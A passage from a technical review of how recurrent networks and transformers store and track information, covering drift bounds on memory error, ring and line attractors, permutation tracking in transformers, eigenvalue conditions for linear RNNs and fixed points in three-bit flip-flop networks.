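These are two different lines that cross only at (0.67, 0.33), so that is the only fixed point left. The original line of fixed points would remain only if the changes happened to keep the two conditions identical, so random changes destroy it.

The eigenvalues of the altered network are −2.00 and −0.03. The state therefore approaches the old line as quickly as before, but then drifts slowly towards (0.67, 0.33) instead of staying put. The line along which it drifts is a slow manifold.

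Rings behave the same way. Ságodi and colleagues took a six-neuron model of the circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading, in which the fixed points form a hexagon, and added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights. Between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points remained, still joined in a closed loop. Their number depended on the direction of the weight change but, within a range, not on its size.

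The persistent manifold theorem, a special case of a result by the mathematician Neil Fenichel, explains why the loop survives. It applies to a connected set of fixed points that is bounded and includes its own edges, and that pulls nearby states back at a rate that stays clear of zero everywhere. After any sufficiently small, smooth change to the system, there is still a set of the same shape, close to the old one, which attracts nearby states. States on it stay on it, except perhaps at its edges, and they move along it at a speed in proportion to the size of the change. (Networks that use max(0, ·) have a kink and aren't smooth, so the theorem needs an extra condition, which the two-unit memory meets.)

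The theorem doesn't specify how small "sufficiently small" is, or how many fixed points will be left. On a ring there are only two typical outcomes. Either stable and unstable fixed points alternate around the ring, or there are no fixed points and the state keeps circling, which is called a limit cycle.

### From drift speed to memory error

Let v be the greatest speed at which the state drifts anywhere on the slow manifold. The distance between the state at time t and the state at time 0 can't exceed the length of the path between them, and that path can't be longer than v·t. (Likewise, a car with a top speed of 100 km/h is at most 200 km away after two hours.) This is true of every starting point, so it is true of the average as well:

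average memory error after time t ≤ v·t.

The same v measures how far the network is from a perfect memory, because a change to the equations no larger than v is enough to stop the drift.

We can check the bound on the two-unit memory by weakening both inhibitory weights by 1%. The eigenvalue for the stored difference, D = x1 − x2, becomes 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. D therefore shrinks at a speed of 0.01·|D|, leaving e^(−0.01t) of its initial value after time t, and the sum of the activities settles at 1.005 instead of 1. The slow manifold is therefore a line close to the old one, with a single fixed point at D = 0. Since D lies between about −1 and 1, the greatest drift speed is about 0.01 and the bound is about 0.01·t.

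| Time | Share of D remaining | Error if D was 1 | Average error over all values of D | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 5 |

At 10 units of time, the bound is close to the worst error and about twice the average. At 500 units it is useless, since it allows an error of 5 on a line that runs from −1 to 1. The bound is loose because it is calculated as if every memory drifted at top speed for the whole delay. Only the most extreme values start at that speed, and they slow down as they approach the fixed point.

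Strengthening the inhibition by 1% instead turns the memory into a one-bit switch. The top drift speed is practically the same, so the bound is the same too. Averaged over all the values they might have stored, both networks end up with an error of 0.5, but only the one with stronger inhibition still stores the sign of D. Predicting this difference requires knowing where the fixed points are as well as how fast the state drifts.

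### What the trained networks did

To find the slow manifold of a trained network, Ságodi and colleagues ran it without noise from 1,024 starting states for 16 times the length of a trial. They kept the points where the state had slowed to less than a thousandth of its top speed, fitted a closed curve through them, and measured the drift along the curve. Points where the drift changes direction are fixed points. They excluded networks whose normalised squared error was above 1%.

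The solutions they describe all had a slow manifold of the right shape. Most were rings with alternating stable and unstable points, though the number of points varied a lot between networks. At the trained length of 256 steps, the average error stayed below the bound. This also held for LSTMs and GRUs, and for networks that tracked two angles at once, whose slow manifold is shaped like the surface of a doughnut.

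This is weaker evidence than it seems. The bound follows from arithmetic for any undisturbed state that stays on the manifold, so a violation would have meant that the researchers had found the wrong curve or that the state was leaving it. The networks had also already trained on delays of 256 steps.

For much longer delays, the fixed points mattered more. The final average error was roughly inversely proportional to their number, as simple geometry would suggest. If a ring has 8 evenly spaced fixed points, 4 of them stable, each memory drifts to a stable point at most 45° away, and on average 22.5° away. With 24 fixed points, these figures fall to 15° and 7.5°. On a limit cycle, every memory is at some time wrong by 180°. So two networks with the same error at 256 steps can have very different errors later. The researchers also used the share of the ring that leads to each stable point to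 calculate how much information survives (four equal shares would preserve two bits), and this predicted the average error too.

It is debatable how much of this was a forecast. The researchers had already run the networks for 16 × 256 = 4,096 steps to locate the manifold, so someone who only wanted to know the error at 4,000 steps could have read it off those runs. The analysis is still useful because it predicts the error at longer delays and explains why the error stops growing.

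The assumptions sometimes failed. In one 256-unit network, the procedure traced the wrong curve. In some ten-unit networks that the researchers built with an existing method for placing fixed points, the state drifted slowly along the ring, but the ring barely attracted nearby states. The state returned to the ring after a push of 0.01 within the ring's plane, but a push of 0.00001 out of that plane typically made it leave permanently. The drift speed along such a ring is therefore irrelevant to a memory that has to survive noise.

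The opposite problem arises in a less common solution, where the hidden state keeps circling while the remembered angle hardly changes. Predicting the error from the state's speed would then greatly overstate it. Ságodi and colleagues therefore count only the motion that alters the output, and extend their theory to cover such cases.

### When the slowest drift gives a growing error

The bound also leaves out noise. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the same speed measure to a new kind of recurrent network, in which inhibition divides each unit's input instead of subtracting from it. The paper compares this network with GRUs, LSTMs and a version of it with subtractive inhibition.

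On the task of tracking an angle from its velocity, the dividing network had a much lower top drift speed than the GRUs and LSTMs. On the task with a remembered target, its top speed was between about 0.001 and 0.0001 per step. At 0.001 per step, the bound permits an error of up to 0.1 after 100 steps, or about 6° on the circle. But the researchers started this measurement from states at the end of a trial, when the network is already outputting the target. It therefore shows how stable the network's output is, which may differ from how stable its memory is during the delay.

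They then tested the networks for up to 2,048 steps. On the velocity task, the dividing network's error kept growing, while the other networks' errors stayed bounded. Gu and colleagues attributed this to noise, because random disturbances add up on a nearly flat ring. A network with separate stable points makes a small rounding error at first, but then corrects most disturbances by returning to the nearest stable point.

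The intact two-unit memory is an extreme case, because noise can erase it even though its drift speed is exactly 0. The bound on its error is therefore 0 at all times. But if noise shifts D by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every unit of time, the typical error after t units is 0.01·√t, which is 0.1 after 100 units and 0.5 after 2,500.

Another weakness of the speed comparison is that it includes only networks in which the researchers found an acceptable ring. Fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs met the criterion, compared with about 90% of the dividing networks, even though it was lenient enough that a curve covering a quarter of the circle could pass. Gu and colleagues made no comparison with GRUs and LSTMs on the task with a remembered target, because they couldn't get those networks to learn it.

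### One task, several kinds of motion

Networks trained to remember an angle tend to learn similar solutions. Other tasks allow more varied solutions, and then the kind of motion a network has learned can indicate what sort of mistake to expect. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 simple recurrent networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks.

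In one task, a network receives two pulses, between 5 and 24 steps apart, and reports which was larger. One trained network stored the size of the first pulse as a position among slow points. In another, the hidden state followed a different limit cycle for each pulse size during the delay, and the second pulse could arrive at any moment without causing an error. Both networks did well on the training range, but with larger pulses and longer delays, the cycling network's output started to oscillate.

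In another task, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and has to produce its own pulse after the same interval. In one network, the hidden state took the same path during both intervals. The first pulse started a countdown from the longest interval in training, and the second moved the state back to an earlier point on the path. If this account is right, the countdown should run out and the network should respond before a second pulse that comes too late, and this is what happened.

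To compare all 400 networks, Turner and colleagues reduced each network's motion to a small graph. Each node represents a region of states that share an output and the same past and future responses to inputs, and each arrow represents an input or the passage of time. They found only a few different graphs for each task.

They built these graphs from very long simulations, so a match between a graph and a network's mistakes is mostly an explanation after the fact. In a harder test, a classifier had to identify a network's graph from its activity on ordinary training trials, and it partly succeeded. Some behaviour left no trace in that activity, such as a second response when the second pulse arrives after the network has already answered. In their third task, comparing two intervals, the connection between the paths and the mistakes was less clear.

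### What a list of connections would have predicted

Turner and colleagues also trained 10,000 networks of just two units, each connected to itself and to the other. The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. One network settles at a fixed point near the target, another ends up on a limit cycle that passes near it, and a third passes through the target and then gradually decays to zero. All three have the same wiring diagram and about the same state at time 10, but neither fact is enough to predict the state of any of them at time 50.

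Adding the connection strengths gives the full equation, but running it predicts errors only for the delays simulated. Predicting errors over longer delays requires the eigenvalue, and calculating it is already an analysis of the flow. With two units, the eigenvalue can be found by subtraction. A simple recurrent network with 256 units has 65,536 recurrent weights, and how fast a memory fades depends on how nearly their effects cancel. Ablation is too coarse to measure this because it removes a weight entirely, while a 1% change can determine whether the memory lasts.

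Still, the wiring is sometimes enough to predict the error. Ságodi and colleagues examined a standard hand-built ring network, where the strength of a connection depends only on how far apart two neurons are on the ring. With N neurons, it has N evenly spaced stable fixed points, with an unstable one between each neighboring pair. The worst long-run error is therefore 180°/N, or about 3° for 64 neurons, so one can predict it by counting neurons. This works because the network is symmetric, and changing the weights can alter the number of fixed points.

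The comparison by Gu and colleagues gives a less clear-cut example from trained networks. On the velocity task, whether inhibition divided or subtracted was correlated with whether the error kept growing. A researcher who had learned this rule could apply it to a new network by checking its components, without looking at the flow. But the rule would have been wrong on the task with a remembered target, because both versions developed nearly the same kind of ring and their errors grew almost identically for 2,000 steps.

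## Transformers that track permutations: predicting success on longer and unfamiliar sequences

A transformer carries no hidden state from one step to the next, so the drift bound used to predict the error in a stored angle doesn't apply to it. Predictions for longer sequences have to start from how the layers combine the inputs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) identified two ways transformers do this when tracking a few objects through a series of rearrangements.

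Each instruction is a permutation, which one can write as a row of digits. The first digit is the position to which the object in position 1 moves, the second digit is where the object in position 2 moves, and so on. Here are four instructions for five objects:

| Instruction | Effect | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | ABCDE |
| 42315 | swaps the first and fourth objects | DBCAE |
| 12534 | moves the third object to the end | DBAEC |
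| 21345 | swaps the first two objects | BDAEC |
| 12354 | swaps the last two objects | BDACE |

The first two instructions combine into the single permutation 32514, which turns ABCDE into DBAEC, and the last two combine into 21354. Applying 32514 and then 21354 also gives BDACE. So one can combine neighbouring instructions in any grouping, as long as their order stays the same, rather than work through the list from left to right.

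Swaps alone can produce any permutation. The number of swaps that produces a given permutation is either always even or always odd, and this is called the permutation's parity. In the table, 12534 takes two swaps and is even, while the other three instructions take one swap each and are odd. The final order is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd instructions, and even otherwise, so counting the odd instructions is enough to find its parity. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible answers, from six to three for three objects and from 120 to 60 for five.

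### Four candidate methods

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations each, for three objects (whose permutations are called S3) and for five (S5). They trained transformers on 90% of the sequences to output the objects' current order after each permutation. Most of the networks started out as Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text.

The researchers considered four methods that such a network might use:

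- Sequential: each layer applies one more instruction, from left to right.
- Parallel: a fixed number of layers finds the answer, however long the sequence is. Such a method exists for S3, but probably not for S5.
- Associative: the first layer combines neighbouring pairs of instructions, the next layer combines pairs of pairs, and so on, so that after l layers each position holds the product of the last 2^l instructions.
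- Parity-associative: a few early layers compute the parity of the result by counting odd instructions, and the associative method supplies the rest of the answer.

Depth alone rules out the method that handles one instruction per layer. A 12-layer network using it could follow only 13 instructions (the first needs no layer), but these networks followed 100. The associative method needs only seven layers for 100 instructions, because each layer doubles the number of instructions combined, and 2^7 is 128.

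### The pattern each method predicts

Li and colleagues used a form of activation patching called prefix patching. They compared two inputs that differ only in their first instruction and therefore lead to different final orders. In the run on the altered input, they restored the original vectors at one layer, at every position up to a chosen point. This measured how much of the sequence they had to restore before the network gave the original answer.

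Let LD be the log probability of the original answer minus the log probability of the altered answer. The normalised logit difference is then

NLD = (LD after patching − LD on the altered input) / (LD on the original input − LD on the altered input).

If LD is 4 on the original input, −4 on the altered input and 2 after patching, the NLD is 6/8, or 0.75. Like loss recovered, the NLD measures a result relative to two reference runs. A value near 1 means the copied vectors contained enough information for the rest of the network to approximately recover the original LD.

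The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the current order, or only its parity, from the vectors at a given layer. Unlike patching, which shows what affects the answer, a probe may find information that the network never uses.

With eight instructions, the four methods predict these patterns:

| Method | Positions to restore after 0, 1, 2 and 3 layers | Positions where a probe can read the current order |
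|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Parallel | 1 at first, all 8 once the computation is finished | all 8 once it is finished |
| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Parity-associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 for everything except parity; all 8 for parity after the early layers | 1, 2, 4, 8, with parity readable everywhere after the early layers |

In the parity-associative method, the last position already holds the parity of the altered input once the early layers have finished. If the two inputs lead to orders of different parity, restoring the earlier positions after that point should produce an answer that is correct except for its parity. Averaged over many pairs of inputs, patching in the middle layers should therefore look about half successful.

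### Two methods in the trained networks

For both S3 and S5, the patching results fell into two clusters, one matching the associative pattern and the other the parity-associative pattern. Two training runs could end up in different clusters even if they differed only in the order of the training data. Each network fell into the same cluster under probing as under patching.

As predicted, patching the middle layers of parity-associative networks produced answers with the wrong parity. In the S3 versions of these networks, a probe on roughly the second layer gave the right order a probability of about one third, as expected if only the parity were readable, since three orders share each parity. Parity-associative networks also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd instructions. The clearest such head in S3 did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with about 3% for the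 nearest equivalent in an associative network.

Li and colleagues warn that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient conditions for a method. The results rule out the sequential and parallel methods as full accounts of what the networks do, but they are only consistent with the associative method and don't establish it. For instance, a network that combined instructions in threes instead of pairs would also show exponential growth, and telling them apart would require measuring the growth rate carefully. The attention in associative networks did form a tree, with each layer reaching further back, but the tree had redundant and crossing branches. The researchers suspect that several trees overlap.

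The parity-associative account doesn't specify how the network represents information about a permutation beyond its parity. In S3 networks, the six orders formed the corners of a triangular prism, with parity along its length and a pair of orders joined by each of the three lengthwise edges. Which orders were paired varied between runs.

### Accuracy on longer sequences

Both kinds of network were nearly perfect on sequences up to roughly the length they were trained on, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, which was generally greater for the associative networks. In these networks, accuracy on the full order and on its parity fell below that threshold at the same length, whereas parity-associative networks kept getting the parity right after they had started to get the order wrong.

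The two explanations account for only some of this. A network that computes parity separately can fail on the rest of the answer before it fails on parity, which explains the gap between the two cutoffs. But the parity-associative method as stated needs about as many layers as the associative one, so it doesn't explain why parity-associative networks fail earlier. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks compute the remaining information in a brittle way, perhaps partly by memorising cases.

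The associative method also doesn't predict the length at which the networks fail. Twelve rounds of doubling would cover 4,096 instructions, yet the networks failed not far beyond 100. To handle 100 instructions, a head has to find a partial product up to 64 positions back. Perhaps the networks never learned to find one 128 positions back, but the study doesn't test this.

Another experiment increased the sequence length in stages. Five GPT-2 networks trained on the first 10 instructions of each sequence, then the first 25, 50 and 100. After the second stage, all five were perfect at length 25. The two associative networks could already handle length 50, while the three parity-associative networks could not. However, this may not be a real prediction. In their later experiments, Li and colleagues sorted networks by accuracy on longer sequences, because that was quicker than patching and probing.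 If they sorted these five the same way, the labels merely restate the result. The main comparison avoids this problem because they sorted those networks by patching and probing, independently of accuracy on longer sequences.

The explanation also helped the researchers steer training. When they first trained a network to predict parity alone, it went on to learn the parity-associative method. This worked even for pretrained Pythia networks, which otherwise tended to learn the associative method.

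### Simplified models that match only familiar inputs

Li and colleagues looked for known methods in their networks. A more common approach is to simplify a network's internal vectors until a pattern appears, then treat that pattern as the explanation. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* tested whether such a pattern still predicts the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

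The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The transformers had to choose the right closing bracket at least ten positions after the opening one. They were perfect on new strings whose structure had appeared in training, nearly perfect on new structures, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second layer used that depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

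An attention head finds a position by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. The researchers made three simplified versions of the network. The first kept only the directions along which the second layer's keys and queries varied most. The second sorted these vectors into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. The third left the vectors unchanged and put all the attention on the best match. Each version could run on any string, so its choices could be used to predict what the full network would do.

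With only 4 of its 32 dimensions left, the simplified network gave nearly the same outputs as the original on familiar structures. On new structures its outputs often differed, and the original was usually right. A version with eight dimensions failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled. Removing dimensions therefore underestimated how well the original would generalise. Putting all the attention on the best match overestimated it, because that version matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

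When the reduced versions made errors, they tended to pick a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number, which gives a clue to the cause. The strongest directions in the vectors recorded whether the depth was odd or even, which was almost enough for familiar strings. The finer distinctions between depths varied less, so the simplification discarded them, although the network needed them for other strings.

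Larger transformers trained on Java code showed a similar gap when they continued programs in other languages. When the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. But Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap. Transformers that translated simple instructions into commands showed a small, consistent gap on sequences longer than those in training, and none on new combinations of a familiar verb.

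Fitting the simplification to unfamiliar inputs as well might close some of these gaps, but then someone has to know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will matter. The researchers also concede that they had no precise prediction of where the vectors for deeper nesting would lie, because they hadn't worked out how the first layer produces them. Their picture of the network described what it did with familiar depths, and nothing in the picture said how to extend it. (They tested small networks and simplified one component at a time, so the effect of simplifying a whole circuit could be larger.)

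### Predicting from the design of the network

With two objects, an instruction either swaps them or leaves them alone, so their final order depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare this problem to a light switch. For one family of networks, a little algebra shows before training which designs can't solve the problem at every length.

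A linear recurrent network multiplies its hidden state by a matrix that depends on the input and then adds a term:

h_t = A(x_t)·h_{t−1} + B(x_t).

This update is simpler than that of an ordinary recurrent network, and it lets a computer process all positions of a sequence in parallel. Mamba and DeltaNet are well-known examples. Most such designs restrict the eigenvalues of A to the range from 0 to 1.

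One number is enough to track two objects if it can change sign. In a minimal example from *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), the number h starts at 1, each swap multiplies it by −1, and every other instruction leaves it unchanged. h is therefore −1 after three swaps and 1 after a million.

Suppose the factor can't be negative. If each swap halves h and adds 1, a run of swaps starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2. To two decimal places, nine swaps and ten swaps both give 2.00, so the network can no longer distinguish an odd number of swaps from an even one. If each swap adds 1 without halving h, h eventually exceeds the largest number the network can store.

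Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, turned this into a theorem about matrices. A linear recurrent network with finite precision and finitely many layers can solve parity at every length only if A has a negative or complex eigenvalue for some input in at least one layer. They then extended the permitted eigenvalue range to between −1 and 1. After training on sequences of up to 40 steps, networks with the new range were perfect on sequences of 40 to 256 steps, while networks with the old range were no better than chance.

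The theorem gives a necessary condition, but a network that meets it can still fail. If training produces a factor of −0.99 instead of −1, the state shrinks to 67% of its original size after 40 swaps and to 8% after 256. Noise that was harmless at the training length could then flip the sign. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports this kind of decline on parity and counting modulo 3. Networks whose state gradually shrinks lost accuracy as the sequences grew, while recurrent networks with exact transitions kept perfect accuracy.

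### Exceptions to the eigenvalue rule

According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), the theorem also depends on exact multiplication. The paper gives a counterexample with the matrix

A = [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64],

whose eigenvalues are 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, applying A once to (0.12, 0.15) gives (0.1152, 0.1536), and applying it again changes nothing. But if the computer rounds every product to two decimal places, the first step gives (0.04 + 0.07, 0.06 + 0.10) = (0.11, 0.16), and the second gives (0.04 + 0.08, 0.05 + 0.10) = (0.12, 0.15). The state therefore alternates for ever, and the network can read the parity from it.

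Checking the eigenvalues for each input separately can also be misleading. The matrices [1, 1; 0, 1] and [1, 0; −1, 1] each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but applying one after the other gives [1, 1; −1, 0], which has complex eigenvalues and returns every state to its starting point after six rounds. A network that alternates between these two inputs can therefore count in cycles, even in exact arithmetic.

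These exceptions may matter in practice. The same paper introduces StateBench, a set of tasks in which a model tracks the values of variables. The researchers trained networks on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. One task counts in cycles, adding a number to a variable and starting again from zero at some maximum. Gated DeltaNet, a relative of DeltaNet, generalised perfectly on this task even with eigenvalues restricted to non-negative values. Under the simple rule, it should have failed. Rounding could be responsible, as the counterexample shows, but the paper doesn't establish that the trained networks use it.

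On a harder task, where the instructions also swap variables, the rule ranked the designs correctly. The restricted version got worse as soon as the sequences exceeded the training length, whereas the version with negative eigenvalues worked up to about ten times that length. The theory doesn't explain this limit, because in theory the version with negative eigenvalues can solve the task at any length.

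The task also has to be deterministic. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained networks on records of running code. A version of DeltaNet with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 learned to track variables and generalised reliably, even when the training text seldom revealed their values. Transformers failed even when the text revealed the values often. But if the updates are random or partly hidden, the network has to track probabilities, and keeping those probabilities correctly scaled requires a non-linear step that a linear recurrence lacks.

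### Theories for transformers

Transformers have no recurrence whose eigenvalues one could check, but comparable results exist for them. Merrill and colleagues show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track permutations of five objects at every sequence length, unless a widely held conjecture about parallel computation is false. The same limit applies to Mamba and similar designs, but an ordinary recurrent network can do the task with one layer. The limit is consistent with the associative method, which needs a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the length, and it doesn't rule out a 12-layer transformer succeeding at length 100.

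Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, predict from the task alone whether transformers will generalise to longer inputs. Their theory covers tasks that a machine with finitely many states can solve. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language in which programs work largely by counting. Earlier work proved that transformers can generalise to longer inputs on any task that C-RASP can express, and experiments suggest that they fail on other tasks. Yang and colleagues found an algorithm that determines whether C-RASP can express a given task.

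The theory distinguishes between tasks that look almost the same, such as recognising strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and recognising strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 characters and tested on strings of up to 150 generalised very differently on these two tasks. C-RASP can't express parity or the tracking of three or five objects, so the theory predicts that the networks studied by Li and colleagues will fail beyond their training length, whichever method they learn. Networks that learned either method did fail.

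### What each forecast requires

The theory based on C-RASP requires only a description of the task. The eigenvalue rule also requires the design of the network and, as the rounding example shows, the details of its arithmetic. Neither requires a trained network, so a designer can use either one to predict failures before paying for training. But this also means that each gives the same forecast for every training run, so neither can distinguish two Pythia networks that saw the same data in a different order and learned different methods.

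Patching and probing can distinguish between candidate methods, but they require the trained network, a list of those methods, and a task whose correct answers are known for altered inputs. They also predict what kind of mistake will come first. A parity-associative network should give an order with the right parity but the wrong arrangement. Simplifying the vectors requires only activations from some set of inputs, with no candidate method, but its predictions are unreliable on inputs unlike those in the set.

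None of these is enough to predict the length at which a particular network will fail. In a linear recurrence, one could read the learned eigenvalues from the weights and calculate how long the state stays distinguishable from noise, as with the factor of −0.99. Li and colleagues offer no equivalent for transformers, and the simplest way to find a transformer's cutoff is still to run it on longer sequences.

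## Three-bit memory with and without fixed points: predicting the response to a push

A push can move a network to states it might never reach by itself, so explanations with the same predictions for ordinary runs can differ in what they predict after a push. Three-bit memory is a convenient test case because there is a standard account of how recurrent networks implement it, but some networks do it differently.

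In the three-bit flip-flop task, a network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The network therefore has to hold any of eight combinations of signs until the next pulse arrives.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units on this task and found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each memory. Another 16 are saddle points, which repel the state along one direction and attract it along all others. When a pulse flips a bit, the state leaves its stable point, passes near a saddle and settles at the neighbouring stable point. The researchers saw no obvious use for the last two fixed points, which have four unstable directions each.

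### Finding the saddles and predicting a flip

A network left to run ends up at a stable fixed point, and running its equations backwards finds the points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, so Sussillo and Barak searched for states where the network hardly moves. If the state follows dx/dt = F(x), then half the squared speed, ½|F(x)|², is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. An optimiser that minimises this quantity can arrive at a fixed point of any kind. They started the optimiser from 600 states that the network had passed through while switching between memories. A search sometimes stops at a state where the quantity is small but above zero. Such a state, called a slow point, can be as informative as a fixed point if the drift is negligible over a trial.

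One of their examples has only two numbers in its state:

dx1/dt = (1 − x1²)·x2
dx2/dt = x1/2 − x2.

This is effectively a one-bit memory, with stable points at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) and a saddle at (0, 0), where the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37. States approach the saddle along (1, −1.37) and leave it along (1, 0.37). Near the saddle, the line x2 = −1.37·x1 therefore separates the states that end at one stable point from those that end at the other.

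That is enough to estimate how large a push flips the bit. Suppose the state is at (1, 0.5) and a push lowers x1 while leaving x2 alone. The line crosses x2 = 0.5 at x1 = −0.37, so the estimated threshold is 1.37. The real boundary curves slightly as it leaves the saddle, and the true threshold is about 1.35. The state returns to where it was after a push of 1.3 but goes to the other memory after a push of 1.4.

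Sussillo and Barak did a similar experiment on the trained network, though they pushed it through its input. For one transition, they increased the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1. The larger the pulse, the closer the state came to the saddle, until it crossed over and settled at the new memory. This is good evidence that the saddle determines the outcome of that transition. But they didn't forecast the critical pulse size, which would have been the stricter test.

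Three independent copies of the one-bit system would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points: eight stable ones, twelve with one unstable direction, six with two and one with three. The search found 26 in the trained network, including more than twelve with one unstable direction and none with two or three. Unless the search missed some points, the network isn't simply three independent copies of the one-bit system.

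Linearisation replaces the network near a point with its Jacobian there. It works only while the linear term outweighs both the leftover drift and the curvature. Sussillo and Barak measured its accuracy on another task, in which the network has to output the average of the last two pulses. They replaced the network with a set of linear systems, using at each moment the one for the nearest of 2,000 slow points. These systems predicted how the network stores a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 (a typical error of about 0.08). They were less accurate for the value that has to move from "last" to "last but one", with a mean squared error of 0.074 (a typical error of about 0.27).

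### Networks trained to avoid the usual solution

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, asked whether a network can do such tasks in another way. They first trained an ordinary network of 128 units as a reference. They then trained a second network on the same task with an added penalty for resembling the first, and a third with a penalty for resembling either.

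To measure resemblance, they took the activity X of the new network and the activity Y of the reference on the same inputs, and looked for the matrix M that best turns one into the other:

linear predictivity = 1 − |XM − Y|² / |Y|².

A score of 1 means one can recover the reference network's activity from the new network's. The score excludes the part of the activity that drives the output, since any two networks that do the task well must share it.

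The penalty should measure how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's activity, not the reverse. Suppose a network keeps the old solution intact and adds a lot of irrelevant activity. The reference then predicts very little of the new network's activity, so a penalty on that prediction would be low and the copy would pass as a new solution. But the new network still predicts the reference perfectly, so a penalty on this prediction would be high. Adding irrelevant activity also lowers two other popular measures of similarity, centred kernel alignment and representational similarity analysis.

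On the flip-flop task, the reference network had the usual eight stable fixed points, along with saddles. The first alternative had no fixed points that stabilised any of the eight outputs. The second had a fixed point near each output, but all eight were unstable. Both alternatives held the bits in oscillating activity while their outputs stayed roughly constant, though slightly but visibly less steady than the reference's.

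The networks also learned to keep a running total of one of two noisy inputs, with a cue to tell them which. Ordinary networks do this with two line attractors, one per cue. The alternatives do have fixed points, but these are unstable, and the state doesn't move along them as the total changes. Listing a network's fixed points is therefore not the same as explaining its memory. (Nor are fixed points irrelevant just because the state stays away from them. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves of 51 frequencies, and the eigenvalues at an unstable point in the middle of each loop gave the frequency almost exactly.)

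Penalizing linear predictivity is bound to lower it, so Qian and Pehlevan needed a separate measure of how much the networks differed. They used dynamical similarity analysis, which fits a linear rule to each network's recent history of activity and then compares the rules, allowing for rotation. By this measure, the alternative networks were much further from the 40 ordinary networks trained on each task than the ordinary networks were from one another.

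The researchers also tested the networks in unfamiliar conditions, with noisier inputs and different trial timing. Under the training conditions, ordinary networks usually did better than the alternatives. With very noisy inputs, the second alternative did moderately better than all the ordinary networks on the running total and the flip-flop, although most networks were almost indistinguishable on the flip-flop. On a third task, remembering an angle, the first alternative was clearly better when noise was high and the delay took up most of the trial, and clearly worse when the delay was short. The second alternative never beat the ordinary networks on this task and may have learned it less well. With two alternative networks per task, it is hard to know which differences come from holding information in moving activity and which are accidents of a particular training run.

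### Which pushes would separate the accounts

Pushing the hidden state of these networks in a chosen direction at a chosen moment would test the two accounts more directly than noisy inputs, which disturb a network at random. Qian and Pehlevan did not run this test, but their next paper contains a formula that helps choose which pushes to try.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, consider a linear network with dx/dt = Ax and output y = c·x. A push v at time t changes the output at a later time T by

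v·q(T − t), where q(s) = exp(Aᵀs)c.

The matrix exp(As) carries any state forward by time s, so by time T a push v made at time t has become exp(A(T − t))v. This changes the output by c · exp(A(T − t))v, which equals q(T − t) · v, where q(s) = exp(Aᵀs)c. Each entry of q(s) therefore gives how much the output depends on the corresponding unit's state a time s earlier.

In the two-unit memory, all four entries of A are −1 and c = (1, −1), so Aᵀc = (0, 0) and q(s) = (1, −1) for every delay s. This agrees with the earlier analysis, where a push along the line of fixed points lasts and a push across it leaves the output unchanged. If both inhibitory weights are 0.99, q(s) becomes e^(−0.01s)·(1, −1), so the effect of a push fades at the same rate as a stored difference.

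For comparison, a hypothetical memory stores a number as the length of an arrow in a plane. The arrow turns once every 20 units of time, and the output is its horizontal component at readout. For this memory, q(s) = (cos(2πs/20), −sin(2πs/20)). The table gives the change in output after a push of 0.1 on the first unit of each memory. The one-bit system starts at its stable point (1, 0.5), with x1 as its output.

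| Time from push to readout | Two-unit memory | One-bit memory | Turning arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | less than 0.00001 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | practically 0 | 0.1 |

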